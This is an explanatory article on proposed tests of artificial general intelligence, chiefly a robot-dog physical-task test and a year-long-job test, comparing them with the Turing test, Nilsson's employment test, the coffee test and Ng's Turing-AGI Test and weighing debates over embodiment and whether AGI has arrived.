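# Running a robot dog and holding a job for a year as tests of artificial general intelligence

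## What do the robot-dog and year-long-job tests ask, and where do such tests come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system about as capable as people across most kinds of task. Writers on the subject roughly agree on that but differ over which tasks and which people they mean. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) meant the broad range of human abilities. They contrasted this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov but couldn't apply its skill to anything else until people reprogrammed it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with well-educated adults, using tasks from the test batteries that psychologists give to people. It scores systems from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent signifies AGI. The systems of late 2025 could solve roughly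 half of the assessments. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, would measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills rather than what it already knows, Fortune (2026) reported.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, concluded that current large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply) count as AGI by reasonable standards, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the four as also granting that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

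Another approach is to watch what a system can do unaided in the world rather than rely on scores. Two such tests are using a robot dog to do unfamiliar physical tasks and holding an ordinary job for a year. No published text appears to describe the two together under these names, so it makes sense to treat them as types of test, each with many possible versions, and not to credit them to anyone in particular.

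### What a system has to do

In the robot-dog test, a general AI system that nobody trained for the robot must use a four-legged robot to do physical tasks it has not seen, without human help. For example, testers might connect a system to a robot dog with a gripper arm, give it the robot's manual, and tell it to find a glove dropped in an office building and bring it to the front desk. If the system works out how to read the cameras and send commands, searches the rooms, takes another corridor when it meets a locked door, and delivers the glove, it passes this task. A full test would need many more tasks. The system fails if an engineer lifts the robot out from behind a chair halfway through, even if the glove reaches the desk. It also fails if its developers spent the previous month training it to fetch gloves with that robot. The robot dog is only a body for the system to operate, so the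 test does not measure whether a machine could match the abilities of a real dog, about which the roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a prediction.

Engineers call a system embodied when it acts through a physical or simulated body with sensors and motors. The robot-dog test requires an embodied system by definition, but the year-long-job test may not.

In the year-long-job test, an AI system must hold a real job for a year, performing as well as a competent employee with no more help than an employee gets. For example, a system working as an accounts clerk passes if it goes through the same induction as a new clerk, pays the right suppliers on time all year, copes when the firm changes its software midway through the year, and asks its manager about as many questions as a good clerk would. It fails if it does excellent work for six weeks but then loses track of what it agreed with suppliers,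 so that a colleague has to recheck every payment. This job requires only a computer and a telephone, but the test would be embodied too if the job were washing dishes in a restaurant kitchen, which requires hands.

A language model by itself only turns input into output. To steer a robot or work through an office inbox, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can act. Both tests therefore measure the model and its harness together, and the same model may pass with one harness and fail with another. Both also need a human baseline, which is the score people reach on the same task with the same tools and information. If a system drops a third of the gloves, only a trial with human operators would show whether it is performing badly or as well as anyone could with that gripper.

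### Criteria and benchmarks

Both tests are meant as criteria for what would count as AGI. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It can rank one system above another even when neither is close to general. A perfect score shows that a system can do the tasks in the set, but concluding that the system is AGI requires a further argument that these were the right tasks.

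People have made that argument too quickly before. *What is AGI?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, cites a 1958 claim by Allen Newell and his co-authors that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Chess was a good benchmark, but playing it well did not show that a machine had general intelligence. Programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s, and in 2013 MIRI still put AGI several decades off.

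School and professional exams can lead to the same mistake. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, pointed out that people design human tests to tell human beings apart, so they assume every test taker has the basic features of human intelligence. An exam in medicine can leave out anything that every medical student can obviously do. Leaving such things out is unsafe when testing AI, because an AI's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at similar tasks, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes. In its example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems from a well-known mathematics benchmark, and several AI models of the time did much worse.

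Open-ended tasks, whose steps and partly whose goals nobody sets in advance, therefore appeal to testers. A year in an accounts office contains hundreds of them. But Adams and colleagues warned that unless testers specify the agent, the tasks and the environment well, they may get a convincing demonstration that other researchers cannot repeat or compare with anything.

The same paper lists conditions for a proper test of AGI, adapted from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray, and some of them could serve as a specification for the two tests. The environment should be dynamic and open, so that the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. The agent should take on new tasks without a programmer changing it, though it may change its own structure as it learns. And the agent's existence should be "long-term and continual". A robot dog in a strange building meets the condition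 of openness, but long-term existence requires something more like a year of employment.

### From conversation to employment

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. In it, a human judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing predicted that machines would eventually play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes.

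Critics have long thought the Turing test too narrow. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, summarized their complaints, among them that the test relies too heavily on language and has no grounding in the physical world. Success at the test has not ended the argument. According to Johnson, researchers at UC San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

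Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a replacement, the employment test, in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, according to the central passage, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson printed a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, including financial examiner, dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. The full bank held more than 1,500 jobs, according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Some jobs in the sample require years of training, while others are open to almost anyone. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and he responded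 by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

The quoted passages don't specify who would judge the work. "Acceptably" presumably means well enough to satisfy whoever would otherwise employ a person. Later in the article, as MIRI noted, Nilsson softened the condition so that showing machines could take over the jobs would be enough, whether or not anyone gave them the jobs. His reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

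MIRI leaned toward this definition of AGI over the others it considered and suggested making it concrete with a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, modeled on the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's license. MIRI admitted that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, but argued that an AGI, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, could train itself in all of them far faster than a person could. The suggestion makes the employment test much easier to run, but it relies on exams again and so has the weakness that Davis describes.

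Nilsson's proposal contains most of the year-long-job test, but it counts jobs and sets no length of service, whereas the year-long-job test follows one job for twelve months. Testing only one job makes another of Nilsson's conditions important. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose ones. Without some such condition, a program written only to process invoices might hold an invoicing job for a year, and nobody would have learned anything about general intelligence.

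### A cup of coffee and a university degree

The best-known physical test, the "coffee test", comes from a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said he doubted there would ever be a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the test is often attributed to him, though he was predicting a failure. Adams and colleagues, including Ben Goertzel, who did much to organize work on AGI, produced the detailed test five years later.

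In their version, the testers place a robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot must ring or knock, explain itself when the door opens, and enter when invited. It then has to find the kitchen, locate the coffee and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and will need to in order to learn how the householder likes coffee, but nobody may help it physically. The paper doesn't specify a time limit or a scorer, though the householder is the obvious judge because the coffee has to suit them.

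Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of houses after a week of learning and practicing in a variety of homes. The task is hard for a robot because vision, speech, planning and handling objects all have to work together, and because nobody has set the problem up beforehand, so the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". Adams and colleagues called the task a special case of Nilsson's employment test, and Foresight Institute observed that Nilsson's list already covers it under "maid and housekeeping cleaner".

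They also claimed that the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat. A team could store a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but programming the movements for each one in every possible kitchen would be too expensive, so the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot with general learning skills that could pick up any similar chore. This may be right, but driverless cars give some reason for doubt. MIRI imagined an AI scientist of the 1960s who takes a self-driving car as a sign that AGI has arrived. Google got its car to drive by methods such a scientist might not have thought of, such as first mapping almost every road, freeway ramp and parking lot in the country with high precision. A company with enough money and enough recordings of kitchens might find a similar way to pass the coffee test. The robot-dog test is meant to prevent this by ruling out training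 on the particular robot and by using tasks the system has not seen.

In the same year, Goertzel proposed a longer test, the robot college student, which MIRI quotes. A robot passes if it enrolls in a human university, takes classes in the same way as the other students, and gets its degree. The university's ordinary examiners judge the robot, so the test needs no new scoring rule. MIRI ranked the test as probably harder than making coffee and easier than the employment test.

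The roadmap paper describes a milder test than Goertzel's. The AI system attends a real high-school class as a figure in a virtual world on a big screen, and it doesn't have to do its own seeing, hearing or moving. Recording equipment turns classroom events into symbols for the system, and where the equipment falls short, people do some or all of that work without the students' knowledge. This is a sensible research plan because it lets people study classroom learning before the robotics is ready, but it would be a far weaker criterion than Goertzel's. Under the rules of the robot-dog test, the hidden human help alone would mean a fail.

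### Two agents with work to do

Rodney Brooks (2018), in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, described two imaginary workers to replace Turing's test, and wanted each to perform as well as a person could be expected to in similar circumstances.

One is a robot that lives with an aging man, whom Brooks names Rodney, and gives him the physical help he needs to stay in his own home. When it cleans up, it has to treat a used tissue on the floor differently from a sock. It has to recognize family, friends, delivery people and strangers who should not come in. As Rodney's speech deteriorates, it has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there", and eventually it supports his weight in the bathroom and helps him in and out of bed. Some of the difficulty is ethical. If the robot notices that Rodney has wet his pajamas and he asks it not to tell his children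 or his doctor, it has to weigh his privacy against his health and later explain how it did so. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the length of the job, which Brooks puts at ten or twenty years. A grandchild who was a baby at the start may be a college graduate by the end and will not want the robot to talk to her as it used to.

The other worker is a planner with no body that receives documents and spoken requests. Brooks gives the example of planning a new dialysis ward for an existing hospital. The system must decide on the layout, equipment, staffing and flow of patients. It must also consider things the brief leaves out, such as how bored relatives get in a waiting room and what happens to patients delayed by bad traffic. Then it has to defend the plan to the hospital's reviewers and to insurers. Brooks also assumes that nobody has designed a dialysis ward before, so the system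 cannot simply learn from thousands of existing ones.

A reader objected to that assumption in the comments under the essay. Humans who design something for the first time often do it badly and improve it over later attempts, so a planner that got the first dialysis ward right would be doing better than people do. The objection seems fair, and it suggests that the human baseline for a new kind of task should be a person's first attempt rather than the polished practice of a profession.

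Brooks gave no score for either worker and conceded that this might disappoint some readers. He argued that, just as nobody earns a PhD by passing a single multiple-choice test, people will find out whether these agents are any good only "by continuously challenging them and evaluating them over many years". This is the older proposal closest in spirit to the year-long job test, but it doesn't specify what result would count as a failure after those years.

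Others have since proposed similar tests. Scientific American (2017) reported that experts wanted to replace Turing's test with a battery of events, including assembling flat-pack furniture. Suleyman's *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023) proposed the test described in its title. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed evaluating AGI as an embodied system, through physical and social interaction. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* recast the question of whether a machine can think as whether it can "hold down a job".

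### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

The most explicit recent proposal to test for artificial general intelligence by having an AI do work is the Turing-AGI Test. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, proposed it in his January 2026 New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*.

The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled human professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs an experience that lasts several days and takes place entirely through that computer, and does not reveal it to the subject in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-center operator and then take calls, getting feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng compares the subject to a remote worker with a fully working computer but no webcam.

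The secrecy addresses a problem with most AI benchmarks, which use a test set fixed in advance. Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to that set, at least indirectly, and that any such set covers only a narrow part of intelligence. He wanted to let judges ask whatever they like, as in Turing's game, but without the deception. The Loebner Prize, a competition that staged the game, showed that a program needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than it needed intelligence.

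Ng also wanted to correct public misunderstanding of AGI. He wrote that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually mean something much less demanding than the public does, and that this confusion misleads high-school students choosing what to study and chief executives choosing what to fund. He would be glad to see every system fail, since that would reduce the hype and make a financial bubble less likely.

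Ng's short letter leaves the organizers to decide how many days and experiences the test includes, who grades the work, and how close to the human's performance is close enough. A single pass would also cover only one kind of work. Keeping the job secret helps, since developers who cannot guess it have to prepare for all jobs, but a competition would presumably need several judges and several jobs before anyone used the word AGI. A few days are also too short to reveal some of the ways a clerk could fail over a year, such as forgetting by May a promise made in March.

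The table classifies the proposed tests by whether the system needs a body and how long the test lasts. Where the proposer gave no duration, the table lists the one the task implies.

| Proposal | Body needed? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (1950) | No | Five minutes of questions, in Turing's prediction |
| Employment test (2005) | For many of the jobs | No length set |
| Coffee test (2012) | Yes | One visit to a house |
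| Robot college student (2012) | Yes | The years a degree takes |
| Brooks's care robot (2018) | Yes | Many years |
| Brooks's planner (2018) | No | Many years |
| Turing-AGI Test (2026) | No | Several days |
| Robot-dog test | Yes | Hours or days, depending on the tasks |
| Year-long-job test | Depends on the job | One year |

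## Are physical skill and paid work good evidence of general intelligence?

Both tests assume that success or failure is evidence about general intelligence. The robot-dog test would be a poor criterion for AGI if a fully general mind could still be unable to pick up a glove, and so would the year-long-job test if specialized invoicing software could do the job. Researchers disagree about both possibilities.

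### Whether a mind needs a body to develop

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) claim in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI cannot emerge in a system without a body, and that a body is the key to convincing people that a system has AGI. Either claim could be true without the other. A system might learn about the world through a robot and then demonstrate its intelligence entirely in writing, or it might learn only from text and do so by steering a robot dog.

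Their argument about development has roughly four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system has to understand the physical world well enough to plan in it.
2. Language leaves out much of what such understanding requires.
3. Only sensing and acting can supply what language leaves out.
4. So a system that learns only from language cannot become generally intelligent.

Almost everyone would agree that general intelligence includes some understanding of the physical world. Tan and Jaiswal give the example of planning a route, which requires knowing how much headroom there is and how much weight the floor will bear. Desk jobs involve the same kind of knowledge, for example when a clerk orders a filing cabinet that has to fit in the elevator.

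The claim about language is less secure. Tan and Jaiswal consider the question "can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer may depend on who owns the banana, whether the meal has started, and whether the fruit is real. Even if ripeness is the only issue, they argue, any explanation eventually relies on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. But everyone else can learn of those experiences through words. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous learned it from others. Text evidently conveys a good deal of bodily experience second-hand. Giving the robot-dog test to a model that had learned only from text would be one way to find out how much.

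Tan and Jaiswal also define embodiment broadly enough to include engagement with a virtual environment. A simulated body would meet their definition, so even if their argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that an AGI must have spent time in a physical robot. They add that AGI would be a lot less useful without physical abilities, though they call this perhaps their least interesting argument. It is probably true, but it doesn't show whether an AGI without them could exist.

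Rodney Brooks had reached a similar conclusion from animal evolution long before he described his care robot. His 1990 essay, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, notes that it took billions of years to get from single cells to animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, while writing and expert knowledge appeared only in the last few thousand. Brooks inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move and react, and that researchers should build robots that can move and react before adding reasoning and language. He also thought it unfair to dismiss the intelligence of elephants because they don't play chess.

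This inference is weak because evolution had to produce the skills for finding food before it could produce abstract reasoning, since animals that can't eat don't survive to have descendants. Engineers don't face that constraint. Language models learned to write essays and computer code before any robot could reliably clean up an unfamiliar kitchen, which suggests that Brooks's order is not the only possible one. His defenders can correctly reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, but that shows only that bodies were needed to produce the training data, not that the system itself needs one.

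In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec similarly observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Tan and Jaiswal apply the same idea to GPT-4, a 2023 language model. It did very well on the American bar exam, which many people fail, whereas billions of people get around and find food every day without considering it an achievement.

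Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to infer physical competence from exam results. It doesn't show that physical competence is the mark of general intelligence, as some people think, because a skill can be very hard to build and still be narrow. A mountain goat crosses a cliff face better than a person can, but it has less general intelligence. Many robot dogs climb stairs using a control policy, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second and may be able to do nothing else. The robot-dog test should therefore give no credit for walking.

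### Whether intelligence has to show itself through a body

Tan and Jaiswal argue for their other claim by elimination. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, they say, recognizing it will depend on a consensus among leading experts. Neither superhuman skill at difficult intellectual tasks nor broad factual knowledge has produced that consensus. They think good results on written tests of common sense would probably persuade some people, but the most convincing demonstration left would be a system that learns and performs a broad range of real-world tasks over an extended period. They predict that most discerning researchers will not be fully convinced until a system controlling a robot has done this in live, uncontrolled conditions.

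This is partly a prediction about what will persuade people, and some researchers have since said they are persuaded without any robot demonstration. The proposed demonstration also combines physical skill with varied tasks, a long duration and uncontrolled conditions, and it isn't obvious that the physical skill matters most. Tan and Jaiswal describe the real world as unpredictable, changing, unrepeatable and impossible to control. A clerk who does no physical work can face all of these conditions when dealing with suppliers, colleagues and tax authorities. Tan and Jaiswal's argument may therefore support a year of employment as a test better than it supports an afternoon of running a robot dog.

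*A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of its actuators or sensors. Tan and Jaiswal had answered this argument two years earlier. They wrote that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language until only abstract planning remained, and that early AI research had shown how much difficulty such abstractions hide. The line between the mind and its sensors and actuators is hard to draw consistently. The definition includes seeing and hearing, and its speed tests include moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse.

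Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who believe AGI has already arrived, go further and say that requiring a body shows a bias against machines. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say that people would consider an alien communicating by radio or a brain in a vat intelligent. They also point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that his paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

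Two readers objected in the comments. Daniel Story noted that the four define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling one's limbs is one of those tasks, the alien on the radio may be intelligent without having AGI in their sense. Will Conner thought they had missed why people ask for a body, which is that general intelligence may require getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. He added that Hawking, who had a body and acted on his own initiative, is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat.

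Hawking lost nearly all movement and remained a great physicist, so moving well cannot be necessary for intelligence. His case is much weaker evidence about whether intelligence can develop without a working body, because he had one until he fell ill in his early twenties. Someone paralyzed from birth would be a better case, though even that person would see, hear and feel. Physical performance can still be evidence of intelligence. You would learn something about a stranger's mind by watching them find everything in an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, even though Hawking's inability to do so was no evidence about his. On this view, passing the robot-dog test should count for intelligence much more than failing it counts against.

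### Work against exams

The case for judging AI by work starts from two complaints about exams. Developers train toward any fixed set of questions, as Andrew Ng argued in support of his multi-day test, and exams isolate abilities that a job demands together. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make both complaints in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They also cite medical research that gives reason to doubt the exams, because models kept answering correctly when key inputs were missing, then became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

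Paid work is also an imperfect test. Once a company knows that the job is accounts payable, it can train a system for that job, just as it can for other tests. This is harder when there is no answer key for a year in a particular office, but the company has a stronger incentive because it can sell the result. Work also combines abilities, which makes success harder to interpret. When a clerk pays the right supplier after a confusing exchange of emails, an observer can't tell from the payment whether the clerk reasoned well, remembered an earlier case or guessed.

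*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors, tests for general intelligence by measuring separate abilities. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from this theory, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and gives each one 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An accounts office that employed GPT-5 for a year might discover the same weakness, but only slowly and after errors that harmed its suppliers.

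*A Definition of AGI* presents its score as a measure of human-level AI, not a direct predictor of automation, and leaves economic measurement to others. Its website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it can't settle arguments about later models.

The main criticism of the definition is that it measures how closely a system resembles a human mind. Its ten abilities come from patterns in people's test scores, and a machine's abilities need not divide the same way. The paper argues for testing the abilities separately rather than through general tasks, because a system might complete a general task with a "compensatory" strategy, using one strength to cover for a weakness. But a system with no lasting memory might do a clerk's job well by keeping excellent notes, and human clerks keep notes too. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that can work through a problem in text before answering,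 which also looks compensatory. If that is allowed, the definition needs a principle for excluding notes. Otherwise, it may not count a system as AGI even if the system can do everything a person can.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect scores for nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would get 90 percent, yet without notes or some other aid it would probably be unemployable after the first week. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to Chen and his colleagues, attributes this problem to the habit, dating back to twentieth-century intelligence testing, of treating intelligence as one kind of thing rather than many related abilities.

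François Chollet objects to both exams and jobs as tests of intelligence if they measure only skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. Suppose two systems do equally well as accounts clerks, one after studying ten million ledgers and the other after a week's induction. Chollet would consider the second more intelligent, but their accounts alone would not show the difference. The robot-dog test fits his view better because it forbids training on the robot and uses unfamiliar tasks.

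Chen and his colleagues reject this emphasis on efficiency. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. That seems right about chess, where the rules stay the same, but jobs change. If the firm changes its software in June, a system that needs ten million examples of the new screens will do the job badly because it learns inefficiently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, objected more broadly that models need so much more data than children to learn a language that the two probably don't learn in the same way.

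A narrow system, such as a program that can only process invoices, could still hold a job for a year. If its builders anticipated nearly everything that happened during the year, its success would be better evidence of their intelligence than of the system's. The year-long job test is good evidence of general intelligence only when the job brings surprises and when, as Nilsson wanted, the same system could have learned a different job.

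### False passes and false failures

A false pass happens when a system passes a test without the ability the test is supposed to detect. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners were unknowingly tensing and relaxing slightly as the taps approached the right number, and Hans was using these movements to tell when to stop.

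Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons have a flexible concept of a person that they can use to reason in other situations. Another example is the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges.

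A test can also produce a false failure, in which the system has the ability but something else gets in the way. A robot dog may understand that it should pick up the glove but have a gripper too clumsy to do it. A system may know how to pay an invoice but get stuck on an accounting program whose buttons it can't read. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, left physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen out of a bet about AGI with Miles Brundage, partly because he didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

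The same benchmark can both understate and overstate a system's intelligence. In Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver has to work out the hidden rule by which colored grids change. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggests that the puzzles may only test whether a model can recognize images. Earlier language models did well on similar problems when someone described the grids in text, so some of the failures may have come from misreading the images. But because the number of possible grids is limited, a system with enough computing power may reach correct answers by brute force. Even on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored far higher with a harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

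Pfungst's method is still a good way to detect these errors. He changed one thing that should have made no difference to a horse that could add. Testers could replace the accounting program with one that has the same functions and a different layout, or ask the clerk to help plan the office move. If the system then does much worse, it may have learned to use particular screens rather than to do the job. For the robot dog, testers could give the system a better gripper, or ask it to describe each movement while a person carries it out. If the glove then reaches the front desk, the earlier failure was mostly due to trouble handling objects.

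The two tests probably err in different ways. A capable system can fail a physical task for many reasons, including flat batteries, slippery floors and bad cameras. An office job depends less on equipment, but a narrow system can pass it more easily if its builders have fitted it closely to the work.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Several people announced in 2026 that AGI existed, including Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, writing in *Nature* in February. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence by behavior alone, and that the same standard should apply to machines. Johnson describes them as ranking the evidence in three tiers. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier includes Olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They believe that leading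 language models have reached the expert tier, which they consider more than we ask of any individual person.

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks no such list could establish the conclusion. His *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) makes three objections to their definition. First, it explains intelligence by "cognitive tasks", which is circular if a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence. Second, it is too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, much as defining gold as a yellow metal would let in fool's gold. Third, it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, without saying what intelligence is. Feser thinks intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that a computer handles only the physical properties of symbols and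 not their meanings, so its output is a simulation however good it becomes, just as stage magic is never real magic however well the trick works.

The criticism of the definition has some merit, but a test only needs a reliable sign of intelligence, and people could reliably identify gold long before chemists knew what it was. The comparison with magic assumes that physical processes can't produce understanding. Everyone agrees that sleeves and mirrors can't produce real magic, but Feser and his opponents disagree about whether physical processes can produce understanding, and neurons also respond to physical properties. One of his readers asked whether he thinks there is any behavior that computers will never manage because it requires intelligence. He doesn't name one in his essay, and if there is none, neither a robot dog nor a year of employment could change his mind.

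Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, took a position between the two in the comments at Daily Nous. He said that, in principle, a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could handle any conversation by keyboard without being intelligent at all. Behavior is evidence of intelligence, but so is how the behavior came about, and we know that a large team of engineers built the machine. The look-up table shows that behavior and intelligence are different things, but it is a weaker objection to an actual test, since nobody could fill in a table for a year of unforeseen events in a real office. Maudlin calls the size of the table beside the point, which is right for defining intelligence, but the size matters a good deal when weighing evidence for it.

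Quattrociocchi and colleagues also distrust behavior as evidence, though not consistently. They say that behavioral similarity alone gives no insight into whether a system can correct its errors or generalize, yet they cite poor performance in real workplaces, which is also behavior, as evidence against AGI. Their own example suggests that some tests of behavior are more informative than others. When language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often gave the same final ratings. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to be confident. A short test that records only the ratings would miss this difference, but work in an accounts office would reveal it the first time the system paid a doubtful invoice.

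OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to Nilsson's employment test. On the office benchmarks that Business Standard lists, Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests automating workflows with several steps. Without human scores for comparison, these results reveal little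 about whether Astra outperforms people, but they don't appear to establish that it does.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI already existed. R&D World reported that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He was clearly counting a narrow success as a general one. Huang repeated the claim after Astra's release, and Marcus complained in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had given no evidence or definition.

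Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also thought there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the same publication that the charter's definition was flawed because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Her objection affects the year-long-job test less, because that test measures whether the system does the job competently, not how much the job is worth. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on one independent benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

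The doubters have also been inconsistent in their standards. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* observed that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten requirements from his bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. The terms of the bet support this complaint. Marcus and Brundage chose four tasks that one might expect of ordinary adults, two at expert level, and four at the limits of the most proficient humans, so an average employee could hold a job for decades and still fail most of them.

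The table shows what each position implies about the two tests. The entries are inferences from published views, since none of these people were writing about the tests.

| Position | Robot-dog test | Year-long-job test (desk job) |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Jaiswal | A pass is strong evidence if the tasks are varied and the trial is long. A failure means no AGI yet. | A pass is impressive but incomplete. |
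| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | A pass adds to a case already made. A failure says little, since they separate movement from intelligence. | A pass adds to the case. A failure matters only if it comes from poor thinking and not from a lack of initiative. |
| Feser | A pass is a better simulation. | The same. |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | A pass is evidence of flexibility if the tasks are truly new. | A pass is evidence of reliability. A failure supports their view of current systems. |
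| *A Definition of AGI* | Mostly outside the definition. | Indirect evidence, because other strengths may cover for a missing ability. |
| Chollet | A pass counts if the system had little relevant preparation. | A pass counts for little unless testers know how much training it took. |
| OpenAI's charter | Relevant only as a sample of physical work. | Direct evidence about one job out of the many it would need. |

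Chen and his colleagues say that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A system might spend a year doing everything its manager requested without ever noticing what else needed doing. An employer would dismiss a clerk who worked that way, and would be right to say that the system had failed the test. Chen and his colleagues could accept those facts and still call the system generally intelligent, because their definition never included holding a job.

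## What happens when a general AI model is given a robot dog?

Since 2025, several companies and research groups have connected AI models to four-legged robots and given them tasks. None of these trials was the full robot-dog test, but they show which parts of it models can already do. The results depend heavily on how much of the robot the model has to control.

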